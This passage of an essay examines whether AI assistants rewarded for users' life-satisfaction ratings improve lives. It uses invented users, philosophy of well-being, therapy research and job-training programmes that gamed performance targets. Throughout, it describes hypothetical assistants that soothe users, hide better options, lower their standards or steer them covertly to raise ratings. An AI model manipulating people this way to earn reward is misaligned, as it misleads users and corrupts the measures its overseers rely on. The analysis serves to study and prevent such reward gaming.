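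Her new rating alone would not show how much of her contentment had survived, because news of a better job lowers satisfaction even in people whom no assistant has soothed. In the earlier example, it took Maya from 4 to 3.4. If the news has the same effect after a month of soothing, which raised her to 5.2, there are these possibilities:

| Maya's response to the disclosure | Her final rating | Change from her original 4 | Difference from a similar person who got only the news (3.4) |
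|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up the lower standards | 3.4 | −0.6 | 0 |
| Keeps about half of the change | 4.0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Keeps the lower standards | 4.6 | +0.6 | 1.2 |

In the top row, a developer who compared Maya's last rating with her first would conclude that the soothing had made her feel worse, when it had only stopped working. The last column measures how much of the soothing's effect remained, but it requires a comparison group of people who learn about the competitor without having been soothed.

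Someone also has to choose which options to mention. Almost anyone would be less satisfied after hearing enough about better lives, so a long enough list would make nearly all contentment look uninformed. It seems reasonable to include only options the person could actually take up, but then someone else has to judge which options are open to Maya.

### A user who would choose the comfort again

Tomas, another invented user, lost his wife in the spring. He rated his life 2, talked to an assistant most evenings for two months, and now rates it 5. He learns that the company rewarded the assistant for raising his rating, and that the assistant kept steering him towards good memories and never mentioned a nearby bereavement group. He says he had guessed most of this, didn't want a group, and is glad he had someone to talk to at night. Two weeks later his rating is still 5.

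On Sumner's theory, Tomas's contentment counts toward his well-being. This seems right, and a developer who looked only at his life conditions would miss that contentment, since no assistant could have given him back what he had lost.

The case is harder if the assistant also told him, falsely, that an earlier diagnosis would not have saved her. In *Welfare, Happiness, and Pleasure*, Sumner (1992) grants that people sometimes prefer a comfortable delusion to a bitter truth, and thinks it "excessively puritanical" to say that reality is always better for them. He argues that reality affects how well a person's life goes when reality matters to that person. People who find out that their achievements, or other people's feelings for them, were a deception are usually hurt and angry, which suggests that they cared whether these things were real.

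So the question is whether Tomas would want to know. Petersen imagines a version of the businessman who would rather not learn certain things, for fear of losing his pleasant life, and guesses that fewer people would deny that this man's life is going well. The procedure can't respect such a wish if it tells people first and then asks whether they mind, so Tomas would have to say in advance what he wanted to hear about. He would have to do this before he started using the assistant, because an assistant that gained from secrecy would have an incentive to persuade him that he was better off not knowing some things.

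### Hidden influence and legitimate change

Other accounts focus on how a person's outlook changed, whether or not the person would still endorse it. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define online manipulation as using information technology to covertly influence someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they make them. They think it can cost people money, but that the deeper harm is to their autonomy.

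Maya can read every word the assistant writes, but she can't see that training selected those words because they raised ratings. If the assistant has learned that she is easiest to console late at night after a bad day, it may also be exploiting a weakness. Whether it "targets" that weakness depends on whether targeting requires a plan, or only picking out moments of weakness and benefiting from them.

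The two approaches can give different results. If an honest but poorly informed friend talked Maya into staying in her job, her satisfaction would fail Sumner's information condition, although nobody had manipulated her. Tomas's assistant may have manipulated him by steering his evenings without telling him, yet he endorses the result. Sumner's theory is about whether Tomas's contentment is good for him, while the definition of manipulation is about how the company treated him.

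*Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, a workshop paper by AI safety researcher Nora Ammann, argues that people's values are naturally changeable, that some changes are legitimate and others aren't, and that AI systems increasingly affect which ones happen. On her working account, a change is more legitimate the more the person directs it and the more able they are to slow, stop or redirect it. Someone who suspects that jazz has something to offer and keeps going to concerts until he loves it has changed legitimately, while someone who learns to love it in a cult that uses drugs and psychological pressure has not. Ammann finds the case of a person whose video recommendations gradually fill up with jazz ambiguous. Maya's case is similar, except that the assistant also replies to what Maya says.

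A developer can apply this account from the first day, instead of waiting to ask Maya at the end of the month. The assistant could tell her at the start what it earns reward for, show her when its advice was drifting from the goal she gave it, and let her change course. She would then judge its influence while she still had most of her original standards.

Ammann also holds that AI systems should not prevent legitimate changes. Suppose Maya's father fell ill and she decided for herself that a dull job close to home suited her. An assistant that kept reminding her of her old ambition to leave would be getting in the way of a legitimate change.

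### Which standards should decide?

The autonomy condition has a well-known problem. Like the woman brought up to approve of her own obedience, Maya may judge the assistant's influence by standards the assistant gave her. To check those standards she would need others, which may also come from someone else's influence. The checking either never ends or stops at standards that nobody has checked.

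A developer can avoid much of this regress by asking only what the assistant changed, rather than looking for standards that nobody has influenced. Everyone's standards come from somewhere, and Maya's came from her parents, schools and employers before she ever used an assistant. The goals she wrote down before the first conversation are good evidence of what the assistant changed because they show her outlook without its influence, even if they don't show what her outlook ought to be.

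But those goals aren't always the right standard, because people learn. Petersen describes a version of this problem in Sumner's theory. Suppose that someone is happy for a time while badly misinformed. Once she knows the facts, she decides that she wasn't doing well then. Later still, with the same facts but different values, she decides that she was. Both later verdicts are informed and autonomous, and the theory has no explicit rule for which one is authoritative. One solution is to always trust the latest verdict, but then how well her life went in that first period would change whenever she changed her mind, even long afterward.

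Maya might say in June that the assistant had fooled her, and three years later that it had taught her to stop tying her worth to her job. A developer has to stop asking her at some point, and when it stops could decide whether soothing her counts as a success.

### Moods, fears and children

It is harder to see how information could undermine a mood than a judgement. The Happier Lives Institute's *Life satisfaction and its discontents* (2025) divides mental states into those that involve pleasurable feelings, desire or reasoning. Maya's view that her job is fine for now is partly a matter of reasoning, so new facts can show that it was mistaken. If she simply feels cheerful after a conversation, there may be nothing for her to be mistaken about. Learning why she feels cheerful might spoil the mood, but it wouldn't show that she hadn't been cheerful.

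This matters more if happiness consists mostly of feelings. On the philosopher Daniel Haybron's *emotional state* view, happiness is a person's overall emotional condition rather than their judgment of their life. If he is right, an authenticity test applied to ratings examines something other than happiness, and an assistant could change how Maya feels from day to day without the test detecting it.

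The procedure's waiting period would still exclude most moods, but only because moods fade, whether or not the assistant manipulated anyone. A pleasant evening in May is over by June, so a rule that counts only what survives would give it no value. Yet Tomas's good nights in the first week did him good, even if he can no longer remember them.

Petersen raises a related objection with the case of a robber who holds a toy gun to your head, counts to ten and walks away. You would not have been terrified if you had known the gun was a toy, so on Petersen's reading, Sumner cannot say that you were badly off during those seconds until you have learned the truth and judged them for yourself. Petersen finds this unconvincing. The case is less damaging than he suggests, because nearly everyone who learned about the toy gun would still say that those seconds were awful. But it shows why a developer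 should apply the test only to gains. If an assistant wrongly told Maya that she was about to lose her job and she spent a month in fear, the company shouldn't be able to dismiss her low rating as uninformed.

The test would also do little to protect children. Petersen notes that Sumner's two conditions apply only to those able to meet them. For small children and animals, the ability to find life pleasant or unpleasant is enough. A toy that kept a four-year-old happy with constant flattery would therefore pass automatically, even though a child that age is easier to influence than Maya.

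Happiness that fails the test may still have value. In another of Petersen's cases, you have time to visit only one of two dying patients. The first would be delighted, but only because he wrongly believes that you like him. The second knows that you would be visiting to ease your conscience, and would be slightly pleased. If only authentic happiness counted morally, you should consider only the second patient, which Petersen finds hard to accept. He notes that Sumner mentions the possibility that inauthentic happiness contributes something to wellbeing. A developer can leave this question open. It can refuse to reward an assistant for contentment that disappears once the facts are disclosed, since that contentment is poor evidence that a life has improved, and still accept that the person enjoyed it.

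### Influence that survives disclosure

If a person is still satisfied after disclosure, they may have thought about the influence and approved of it, or the influence may simply have been strong, and their rating would look the same either way. Cheng and colleagues found that AI labels did not reduce the influence of a reply. Those labels disclosed far less than the disclosure proposed for Maya would, since they gave no information about training or omitted options, but the result does suggest that people can know about an influence and still be affected by it. This is why the procedure also includes asking users whether they are glad their outlook changed.

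Some users would probably say yes to anything the assistant had done. Sharma and colleagues found people on Claude.ai who addressed the assistant by titles such as "Master", asked its permission for everyday decisions and told it that it knew better than they did. They point out that deferring to someone isn't always harmful. But a person who defers this completely can't judge the assistant independently.

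The same study shows which mistakes people tend to notice without help. In about 50 cases, users had come to believe elaborate conspiracy theories or other distorted accounts of events that the assistant had supported, and most went on believing them. Some ended relationships or sent confrontational messages as a result. In about 50 others, users sent messages that the assistant had drafted and often regretted it at once. Among rated conversations, those with signs of an adopted false belief received a thumbs-up more often than average, while those with signs of a regretted action received one less often. So relying on user complaints would catch the regretted messages but miss the false beliefs. In the main sample, the researchers found no user who had clearly taken on a value judgement that wasn't their own, but they could detect this only if the user recognised it during the same conversation.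 Users whose standards have dropped are unlikely to notice in that time, which is a reason for someone to tell them.

Telling them may not be enough. The article *Authentic Happiness* (2010) argues that Sumner's conditions of authenticity commit him to an extreme form of subjectivism. This could cause trouble for his rule that missing information matters only if it would change the person's evaluation. If the assistant has convinced Maya that wanting more from work is ungrateful, and no fact about pay or hours can now change her mind, then by this rule she isn't missing any information that matters. The more thoroughly an assistant influences someone, the more easily that person's contentment passes the information condition, leaving only the undeveloped autonomy condition to rule it out.

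Training could push an assistant in this direction. Suppose the company rewards only the part of Maya's rise that survives disclosure, and let s be the share that survives on average. Soothing earns 1.2s. Helping her look for a job earns 0.9 on average, as before, if we assume that satisfaction with a new job survives intact. Soothing therefore wins only if

1.2s > 0.9, which means s > 0.75.

If the assistant reassures Maya crudely and 30% of the effect survives, it earns 0.36, far less than it would for job help. This improves on the original reward, which favoured soothing. But another version of the assistant might ask gentle questions until she says for herself that work isn't everything. People hold on to conclusions they think they reached themselves, so perhaps 80% of that effect would survive, and the assistant would earn 0.96. Training would then favour the kind of influence that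 is hardest to disown. A developer who used the procedure only to check finished models would create less of this pressure.

### Who should tell the user?

The assistant can't make the disclosure, because its reward depends on the answer, and the company has an interest in the answer too. An independent body would be better, but its wording could still influence people. Maya might answer differently if she read that the assistant "was designed to support you and sometimes encouraged a calmer view of work" than if she read that it "learned to talk you out of wanting a better job", though both descriptions could be accurate. According to the OECD, even the order of questions affects how people rate their lives.

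A developer could measure the effect of wording by sending different accurate wordings to randomly chosen groups of users. Suppose people in Maya's position averaged 4.9 after the mild version and 3.8 after the harsh one. The wording would account for a difference of 1.1, almost as large as the 1.2 that soothing produced, and the developer could learn little from the ratings about what the assistant had done. If the two averages were close together, the developer could trust the ratings more.

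## Is there a sharp line between feeling better and living better?

Testing whether Maya's contentment survives disclosure makes sense only if some rises in her rating are real gains and others aren't. A critic could deny this distinction, because people who feel better are living better in at least one respect, and almost everything that helps people also changes how they feel or what they expect. If no line divides feeling better from living better, a developer who rewards an assistant for making users content has done little wrong.

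### A pleasant evening is part of a good life

An assistant that gives Maya a month of better evenings has improved a month of her life. Her "life conditions" stay the same only because the term is defined as everything except her feelings. That definition doesn't show that feelings matter less than hours or money.

Comfort does make a life better, and hedonists, desire theorists and objective list theorists can all accept that. But we can infer little about the rest of a life from the value of one part. Income also matters, yet an assistant that raised people's pay by getting them to work every weekend would improve their lives by less than the pay rise suggests.

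A company could honestly sell an assistant that cheers people up after work, judge it by whether they enjoy their evenings, and claim nothing more. But an improvement in Maya's mood isn't evidence about her debt or working hours.

### Tom's recovery

Tom, another invented user (not Tomas, the widower), used to rate his life 7. When he became depressed, he rated it 3, although he had the same job, marriage, friends and flat. After six months of therapy and medication, he rates it 7 again. His doctors seem to have raised his rating without changing his circumstances, which is what Maya's assistant is accused of doing. Meditation teachers and Stoics also change people's feelings and expectations on purpose, and few people think this is a trick.

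Tom's health is a life condition, and it has improved. But a company could say that Maya's worrying was bad for her health too.

It is more useful to ask what each rating responds to. While Tom was depressed, he might have rated almost any life a 3, including his own with a pay rise. Now that he is well, his rating would fall if he lost his job and rise if he found a better one. Treatment removed a distortion, so his rating is now better evidence about his life. Maya's 4 already reflected her overtime and debt. Soothing her makes her rating respond less to them, so it becomes worse evidence about her life.

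Tom and Maya also differ in what they know. Tom's doctors don't need to hide anything from him, but Maya's contentment depends partly on not hearing about the competitor with better pay and hours, which she would want to know about. Sumner's requirement that satisfaction be informed captures this difference. Someone who takes up meditation to want less is closer to Tom, because they chose the change and can watch it happen.

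### Does therapy make people more accurate?

This defence of Tom's treatment assumes that depression distorted his judgement, and cognitive behavioural therapy rests on the same assumption. A patient notices a thought such as "I'm a failure", looks for evidence for and against it, considers other explanations and revises it to fit what they find. *The epistemic relevance of cognitive behavioural therapy* (Bamboulis and Bortolotti, 2022) describes a student, Susie, who gets a mediocre mark on a test and is certain she will fail the whole course. Therapy might lead her to ask whether this was the hardest test, whether she was tired, or whether it covered material the class hadn't reached.

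A rival theory, *depressive realism*, holds that depressed people judge themselves more accurately than others do. It began with experiments in which people estimated their control over things they couldn't control. If this were true of Tom, his 3 might be accurate and his 7 too high.

The evidence that depressed people are more realistic is weak. Moore and Fresco (2012), in *Depressive realism*, combined 75 studies with 7,305 participants and found an overall effect of only 0.07 standard deviations. Neuroscience News' *New Study Undermines the Theory That Depressed People Are Just More Realistic* reports that Amelia Shepley Dev and colleagues failed to replicate the effect with newer measures. *Costs and benefits of realism and optimism* (2015), a review, calls the idea that people must distort the truth to be well "too simplistic".

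There is also some direct evidence on how therapy affects people's judgement. *The Long-Run Effects of Psychotherapy on Depression, Beliefs, and Economic Outcomes* (Bhat, de Quidt and colleagues, 2023) follows up two randomised trials in Goa, India, in which 775 depressed adults received either brief therapy or a control condition. Four to five years later, the researchers found 589 of them and gave them a paid work task. Participants estimated their chance of ranking in the top half of a group of ten, then revised their estimates after each of a series of imperfect hints about their rank.

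People in the control group were overconfident and stayed that way because they largely ignored bad news. When the news was good, they moved their estimates about 73% as far as probability theory prescribes. People who had received therapy started out equally overconfident but reacted more evenly to good and bad news, and ended up less overconfident. Most of the experts the researchers surveyed had expected the control group to treat good and bad news alike and therapy to make people more optimistic.

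The results support the accuracy defence only in part. The treated group reacted more evenly to good and bad news, but mainly because they responded even less to good news than the control group did, which moved them further from the ideal response to it. They also rated themselves as more patient and more altruistic, but showed no such change when their choices had real stakes. Therapy may have corrected an unfairly low opinion of themselves, or it may have raised that opinion without making it more accurate.

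Some philosophers doubt that accuracy is the point of therapy. Ratnayake argues that cognitive therapy makes people's judgements of themselves more positive, not more accurate, and that this protects them from anxiety and depression. Bamboulis and Bortolotti reply that even if Susie really is about to fail, she has made progress because she now weighs evidence instead of accepting the first gloomy thought. On their view, a correct prediction reached through bias isn't an achievement of reason.

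They also concede that some helpful beliefs are false. Many people think they drive better than average or that their marriage will not end in divorce, and such illusions can keep them working towards their goals. A hopeful belief can even come true because someone holds it, as when a student who expects to pass studies harder and does pass.

This defence of optimism would apply to an assistant that told Maya she was likely to interview well, since she might then apply for more jobs and prepare better. It doesn't apply to telling her that her present job is fine, because believing that gives her no reason to do anything that would make it true.

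Other reappraisals are no more or less accurate than the thoughts they replace. Maya's manager may be both exploiting her and under pressure from above. A therapist could reasonably encourage someone who can't leave such a job to focus on the pressure the manager is under. Medication doesn't work by giving people reasons. The therapy in Goa mainly taught people how their activities affected their mood and encouraged the activities that improved it.

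So accuracy can't be what makes every good treatment good. Whether a pill or an argument helped Tom, his recovery differs from Maya's soothing if he can still notice when something in his life goes wrong.

### Does a better mood improve the rest of life?

A different argument is that a good mood has practical benefits, so an assistant that cheers people up will also improve their health, work and relationships. In *The Benefits of Frequent Positive Affect*, Lyubomirsky, King and Diener (2005) reviewed 225 papers covering more than 275,000 people and concluded that happiness often leads to success as well as resulting from it.

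Some of their evidence comes from studies that measured happiness first and success later. The table gives the average correlations, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The researchers calculated each average twice, once counting every study equally and once giving larger studies more weight.

| Later outcome | Every study counted equally | Larger studies given more weight |
|---|---|---|
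| Work | 0.24 | 0.05 |
| Social relationships | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| Health | 0.18 | 0.09 |

The first figure for work looks substantial, but a correlation of 0.05 accounts for only about a quarter of 1% of the differences between people. In a study of 44 employees, happier people tended to get much better ratings from their supervisors three and a half years later (a correlation of 0.47). In a study of 7,882 people, cheerfulness barely predicted income 19 years later (0.03). The two results may differ partly because the studies measured different outcomes, and supervisors may like cheerful staff, but results from small studies are also less reliable.

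Experiments give better evidence about causes. People became more sociable and helpful after researchers improved their moods with small gifts, films, music or a coin left for them to find. These effects were large but short-lived. Lyubomirsky and colleagues knew of no experiment that had raised people's happiness over a long period and then checked whether their lives went better.

Their explanation of the benefits is that people take a good mood as a sign that things are going well, which frees them to pursue new goals. One study in the review found that students who had just had a positive experience were more interested in hearing about weaknesses relevant to their goals and careers. After a good evening, Maya might therefore be readier to hear what is wrong with her CV. But if she takes her good mood as a sign that all is well when it isn't, she may see no reason to look at her CV.

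The review also counts a weaker intention to quit as a benefit. That suits employers, but it could be bad for Maya, whose way out is to quit. In two of the review's studies, employees in better moods were less likely to intend to quit, with correlations of −0.38 and −0.33, though that may be partly because people with good jobs are both happier and keener to stay.

Later studies tested cause and effect outside the laboratory. In *Does Employee Happiness Have an Impact on Productivity?* (2020), Bellet, De Neve and Ward asked about 1,800 sales workers at 11 British Telecom call centres to rate their week by clicking one of five faces. The researchers used the weather to separate the effect of mood from that of a good sales week. Gloomy weather near a call centre made its workers less happy, while customers called from all over the country. Comparing centres in the same week, the researchers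 estimated that a one-standard-deviation rise in a worker's happiness led to 18–24% more sales, or four to six more a week.

The method assumes that the weather affected sales only through workers' moods. The later journal version of *Does Employee Happiness Have an Impact on Productivity?* tightened the comparison by accounting for how much of the weather workers could see from inside their buildings, and it still found a positive effect. Happier workers did not come to work more often or take fewer breaks. Bellet and colleagues mention a study of American call centres in which workers in better moods worked more slowly.

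The sales benefit British Telecom, but the result doesn't show that the workers' own lives improved. If Maya were happier, she might well do more for her employer during her unpaid overtime.

Most of the evidence on health is self-reported. Kushlev, Heintzelman and colleagues (2020), in *Does Happiness Improve Health?*, tested a three-month happiness programme in a six-month trial with 155 adults. Those who took the programme reported more healthy days and fewer sick ones. Such Science's *Happiness and health* reports no effect on body mass index or blood pressure. Society of Clinical Psychology's *Can Happiness Make Us Healthier?* suggests that happiness may affect only some aspects of health, and calls for trials that measure things such as body temperature or mucus. Lyubomirsky and colleagues had already warned that people in a good mood tend to rate everything more highly, including their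 health, job and marriage.

The Goa follow-up comes closest to the missing long-term experiment. The more effective of its two programmes, six to eight sessions for adults with moderately severe depression, reduced the share who were depressed by 13 percentage points about five years later. Across both programmes, Bhat and colleagues found no significant effect on earnings, hours of work or household spending. About a quarter of the control group had jobs, and the researchers could rule out a 5-point increase in that share. Participants reported better sleep. Most were women, who face many barriers to working outside the home in that part of India, so better mental health might do more for people with more opportunities.

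A better mood can therefore improve life conditions, but the gains are uneven, and the largest were found in short experiments. The argument is also meant to remove the distinction between feeling better and living better, yet it depends on that distinction, because claiming that one causes the other requires telling them apart.

### Teachers and friends also change people's standards

Teaching, friendship and good advice all change how people judge their lives. A friend who persuades Maya that her career isn't a race has lowered one of her standards, perhaps wisely. It seems unfair to call that tampering when an assistant does it.

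But good influence often raises standards. Suppose a man rates his singing 7 and takes lessons for a term. He now sings better, but he also hears mistakes that he used to miss, so he rates himself 6. The lessons worked, but if an AI assistant had taught him, a company that rewarded it for his satisfaction would score the term as a loss of 1 point. Training on that score would favour praising singers over teaching them to hear their mistakes.

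Friends and teachers face such pressures too. A friend may flatter Maya to keep her as a friend, and a singing teacher depends on fees. But they usually have other aims, and a friend who has heard about the overtime for a year may lose patience and tell her to leave the job. The objection to the assistant is that its training selects the changes to her standards that raise her rating, not that it changes her standards at all.

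### A vague boundary with clear cases

These arguments show that the boundary is vague, but it is still useful. Midnight is night, even though nobody can name the minute when evening ends. The cases below range from a clear gain to a clear failure.

| What happens | Does it help the person see their life clearly? | Is the person better off? |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment lifts Tom's depression | Yes | Clearly |
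| Susie stops being certain that she will fail | Probably, since she has weighed more evidence | Probably |
| The assistant reminds Maya that her manager is under pressure too | Partly, because the fact is true but selective | Unclear, and it depends on whether she can leave |
| The assistant soothes Maya and never mentions the competitor | No | In her mood, but she may miss a better job |

People will disagree about the third row, and a developer who built a product around cases like it would need a better reason than higher ratings.

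### What the dispute changes for a developer

Suppose the difference is only one of degree. Let v be the value of a one-point rise from soothing, compared with a one-point rise from a better job. Someone who thinks that comfort is worthless sets v at 0, and someone who sees no difference sets it at 1. Using the earlier numbers, a month of soothing is worth 1.2v to Maya and a month of job help is worth 0.9 on average. Soothing is better for her only if

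1.2v > 0.9, which means v > 0.75.

In the reward, v is always 1. A developer who thinks comfort is worth half as much as a better job would value the soothing at 0.6, but training would still favour it. So the reward can be wrong even if there is no sharp line.

The same problem arises when comparing users. If Tom's rating rises from 3 to 4.2 partway through his recovery, that is the same 1.2-point gain Maya had when the assistant soothed her. A signal that treats the two gains the same will encourage whichever is easier to produce, so an assistant could cheer Tom up every night while he puts off seeing a doctor.

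If feeling is all that matters, as a hedonist would say, the objection depends only on how long the comfort lasts and what it displaces. A hedonist should still object to a reward based on the first month, because cheering Tom up every night could score higher than persuading him to get treatment that would help him for years. The more effective programme in Goa still had an effect about five years later and spared people nine months of depression on average, while the relief from loneliness that De Freitas's group measured was gone by the next day.

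Asking users whether the assistant helped them wouldn't settle the question either. In both Goa trials, people who had been through the programme thought more highly of its effect than the control group did, by a similar amount. But only one programme had a detectable long-term effect on depression. Bhat and colleagues suggest that patients find it hard to tell the effects of treatment from a recovery that would have happened anyway.

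Several practical conclusions therefore hold on both views:

| Conclusion | If only feelings matter | If life conditions matter too |
|---|---|---|
| Comfort is a real benefit | Yes | Yes, alongside others |
| A rating at the end of a chat is a poor reward | Yes, because the mood may fade | Yes, also because it says little about the rest of life |
| The assistant shouldn't keep people from treatment or friends | Yes, if they would be less happy later | Yes |
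| Lowering Maya's standards for good is a failure | Only if she ends up feeling worse than she otherwise would | Yes, if she could have had a better job |

The real disagreement is in the last row, but it is narrower than it looks because standards affect how Maya judges her life, while a hedonist cares about how she feels. If she expects less but is as tired and worried as before, her life satisfaction score rises, yet a hedonist has no more reason than anyone else to call that an improvement.

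## Would objective life outcomes be harder to fake?

Nearly all the signals described so far come from the user, as a rating, a click or the mood of a message. A developer could instead reward the assistant when records kept by other people show that the user's life has improved, for example when Maya's pay goes up or her loan shrinks. An *objective indicator* measures life conditions without relying on the person's own report. Most of the outcomes Anderson and colleagues want developers to measure, such as less regret and greater clarity, don't qualify, because someone has to ask the user about them.

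An assistant rewarded when Maya's pay rises would gain little by consoling her. But her pay can rise without her life getting better.

### Six records a developer could use

| Indicator | Who records it | Can the assistant change the record without changing the fact? | How it could raise its reward without helping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment and pay | Employers and tax offices | Rarely | Push people into any job, or into longer hours |
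| Debt | Lenders and credit agencies | Yes, if the user pays off a card with an unrecorded loan from a relative | Talk people into skipping the dentist to make repayments |
| Sleep | A watch or ring that senses movement and pulse | Yes, since the device may count lying still as sleep | Discourage late evenings with friends |
| Use of health services | Clinics and insurers | Rarely, unless the user goes to a clinic outside the system | Discourage visits to the doctor |
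| Qualifications gained | Colleges and exam boards | Yes, if it writes the coursework | Steer people to easy courses they don't need |
| Time spent with others | A phone's location and call log | Yes, since sitting alone in a crowded café can look like company | Urge people to see relatives who upset them |

Payroll and clinic records are the hardest to falsify, because the institutions that keep them have their own reasons to get them right. But an assistant can earn a reward based on accurate records without improving the user's life. Suppose it receives a reward of 1 if a user is in paid work on the last day of the month, and 0 otherwise. An unemployed nurse expects to hear about a hospital post in five weeks. If the assistant persuades her to take warehouse shifts now, it gets the reward, even if waiting to hear from the hospital would have been better for her.

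It isn't even clear whether a drop in health service use is good, since fewer visits may mean that someone is healthier or that they have stopped seeking help. When Tom was depressed, the best thing an assistant could have done was send him to a doctor, which would have counted against it if fewer visits were scored as better.

Maya's payroll record doesn't show the main problem with her job, because her overtime is unpaid. If she moved to a job with the same salary and went home on time, her recorded pay wouldn't change. If she kept her job and delivered parcels at weekends, her pay would rise and her debt would fall, but she would have even less time to herself.

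An assistant rewarded for raising Maya's pay could also still gain by changing how she feels. If she is ashamed of her debt, or thinks a free evening is wasted, she will take more shifts. So rewarding high pay instead of high ratings could lead the assistant to make her more discontented than she has reason to be, rather than too content.

### Do records and feelings agree?

The more closely objective records and reported feelings agree, the less it matters which one a developer rewards. They do agree to some extent. *Objective Confirmation of Subjective Measures of Human Well-Being* (Oswald and Wu, 2010) used a government telephone survey in which 1.3 million Americans rated their satisfaction with their lives on a four-point scale. The paper calculated how satisfied people were in each state, after adjusting for differences in income, age, education, marital status and employment. It then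 compared the results with other economists' ranking of the states, which was based on objective measures such as sunshine, commuting time, violent crime and air quality. The ranking weighted these measures using wages and house prices, on the theory that people accept lower pay or more expensive housing to live somewhere pleasant.

The correlation between satisfaction and the ranking was 0.6, so the ranking accounted for 0.6² = 36% of the variation in satisfaction between states. A correlation of 0.6 is about as high as the correlation between people's answers to the same question two weeks apart. Hawaii and Rhode Island were exceptions. Hawaii came 38th in the ranking but had the second most satisfied residents, while Rhode Island came 12th but was among the ten least satisfied states.

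For a developer, this is more reassuring about averages than about individuals. Each state's figure averages the answers of thousands of people, whereas Maya's rating is one person's. Oswald and Wu had also removed the effects of income and employment, so the comparison is between places. A reward based on satisfaction alone would start as a fair guide to where people live well, but it might not remain one once an assistant was trained to raise it.

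People's feelings did not match their records in Moving to Opportunity, a US government experiment that enrolled 4,604 low-income families between 1994 and 1998. The families lived in public housing in very poor areas of Baltimore, Boston, Chicago, Los Angeles and New York. A lottery decided which families were offered vouchers towards private rents. One group could use the vouchers only in areas where fewer than 10% of people were poor, another could use them anywhere, and a control group got nothing from the programme. *Neighborhood Effects on the Long-Term Well-Being of Low-Income Adults* (Ludwig et al., 2012) analysed interviews held with 3,273 of the adults 10 to 15 years after enrolment.

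| Outcome | Effect of being offered a voucher (standard deviations) | Could it be chance? |
|---|---|---|
| Economic self-sufficiency | No detectable effect | Yes |
| Physical health | +0.06 | Possibly |
| Mental health | +0.07 | Possibly, though less likely |
| Happiness | +0.10 | Unlikely |

Only about half of the people offered a voucher used it to move, so the effect on those who did was probably about twice as large. Ludwig and colleagues estimate that a 13-percentage-point fall in neighbourhood poverty raised happiness by as much as the happiness gap between families whose incomes differ by $13,000. The control families' average income was only about $20,000.

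An assistant rewarded for users' earnings would have gained nothing by helping these families move. Yet more than three-quarters of the adults had said that getting away from gangs and drugs was one of their two main reasons for wanting to leave, and only 6% or 7% had named getting a job. People who were offered vouchers later felt safer in their streets and reported fewer problems with their housing. So their happiness was better evidence than their earnings of whether they had got what they wanted.

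A reward based on the parents' happiness or earnings would also have missed the effects on their children. Ludwig, Duncan and colleagues (2013), in *Long-Term Neighborhood Effects on Low-Income Families*, found that girls in families with vouchers did better on some measures and boys did worse. *Early-childhood housing mobility and subsequent PTSD in adolescence* cites a 2014 analysis in which 6.2% of boys in the low-poverty voucher group had post-traumatic stress disorder, compared with 1.9% of boys in the control group.

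### What job-training agencies did for their bonuses

Economists have learned a good deal about rewarding objective outcomes by studying the Job Training Partnership Act, a US federal programme of the 1980s and 1990s. Local job-training agencies received extra money if they met targets such as a minimum share of trainees in work. *The Performance of Performance Standards* (Heckman, Heinrich and colleagues, 2011) brings together research on how the agencies responded.

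One response was to choose when to report. An agency could formally end a person's enrolment on any day up to 90 days after the training finished, and it reported whether the person had a job on that day. Agencies tended to report people with jobs at once and to delay reporting the others in case they found work. Courty and Marschke, in a chapter of Heckman and colleagues' volume, calculate that this raised the reported employment rate from 47.0% to 58.3%, although the training was the same and every reported job was real.

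Agencies also had to decide whom to report before the accounting year ended. Suppose that N trainees have left an agency so far this year, E of them into jobs, and that the target is a share S. The agency can let go of

E/S − N

unemployed trainees before it falls below the target. With 100 leavers, 66 of them in work, and a target of 60%, that makes 66/0.6 − 100 = 10, and the agency does best to keep any others on its books until next year. An agency that has already missed the target should let all its unemployed trainees go at once, so that they don't drag down next year's figure. The dates on which trainees left fitted this reasoning.

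In *An Empirical Investigation of Gaming Responses to Explicit Performance Incentives*, Courty and Marschke (2004) conclude that manipulating dates harmed the programme's true goal. Agencies were more likely to cut training short in June, the last month of the accounting year, and people in training that month gained less in later earnings. Agencies that manipulated dates more also raised their trainees' earnings less. A company could similarly end a user's measured month on the day she signs a job contract.

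The targets also affected whom the agencies enrolled. Most targets counted how many trainees had jobs afterwards, whether or not the training had helped, so an agency could do well by taking people who would have found work anyway. Caseworkers said they gave the targets little weight, but they still favoured applicants who were likely to get jobs. Heckman and colleagues think critics exaggerate this problem, known as *cream skimming*. Differences in who took part came mostly from people's own choices and from whether they had heard of the programme. Training also raised earnings by about the same amount at most skill levels, so picking the more employable wasted little money. Rewards can also lead agencies to enrol people who are likely to do less well, as Courty, Kim and Marschke found for one subgroup in a study of enrolment incentives. An assistant can't usually turn users away, but if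 its reward depended on their finding work, it could learn to give its best help to graduates with good CVs.

The targets were meant to stand for a lasting rise in earnings, but they predicted it poorly. In an experiment at 16 training centres, a lottery admitted some applicants and kept others out for 18 months, so researchers could measure how much the programme raised earnings. Heckman and colleagues sorted the trainees into 43 overlapping groups by characteristics such as age and schooling, then compared each group's results on the official measures with its gain in earnings. Among women, groups whose hourly wage was a dollar higher at the end of training gained about $578 less over 18 months, though chance could explain this. Among men, having a job at the end of training was associated with larger gains. No measure accounted for more than about an eighth of the differences in gains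 between groups, and checking people three months later didn't help. This may be partly because the gains were hard to estimate for groups of this size. Still, four of six other studies that Heckman and colleagues reviewed reached similar conclusions.

Rewarding an assistant for the change in a user's earnings could credit it with recoveries it didn't cause. People's earnings tend to dip just before they enter job training, and would have recovered somewhat without it. People may well turn to a wellbeing assistant at a low point too. To separate the assistant's effect from this recovery, a developer would need to compare its users with a randomly chosen group who didn't have it.

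### Campbell's law

The job-training case illustrates *Campbell's law*. The American psychologist Donald Campbell argued in the 1970s that the more people rely on a number to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the activity it is supposed to monitor. The agencies' timing corrupted the number by making an employment rate of 58.3% misleading, and it distorted the activity by ending some people's training early.

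*A General Test of Gaming* proposes a test of this idea. If people are gaming a measure, its correlation with the true goal should fall once rewards depend on it. Courty and Marschke found evidence of such a fall in a public organisation, which their chapter identifies as the job-training programme. So a developer can't show that an indicator is safe to reward just by showing that it tracks good lives today.

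The chapter also includes a simple model of how an accurate record can misdirect effort. An agent spends effort e on each of several tasks. Each unit of effort raises the measure by m and the real goal by v, and effort carries a penalty of ½ce², so each extra unit adds a larger penalty than the one before. An agent that maximises the measure minus this penalty chooses e = m/c, whereas maximising the real goal minus the penalty gives e = v/c.

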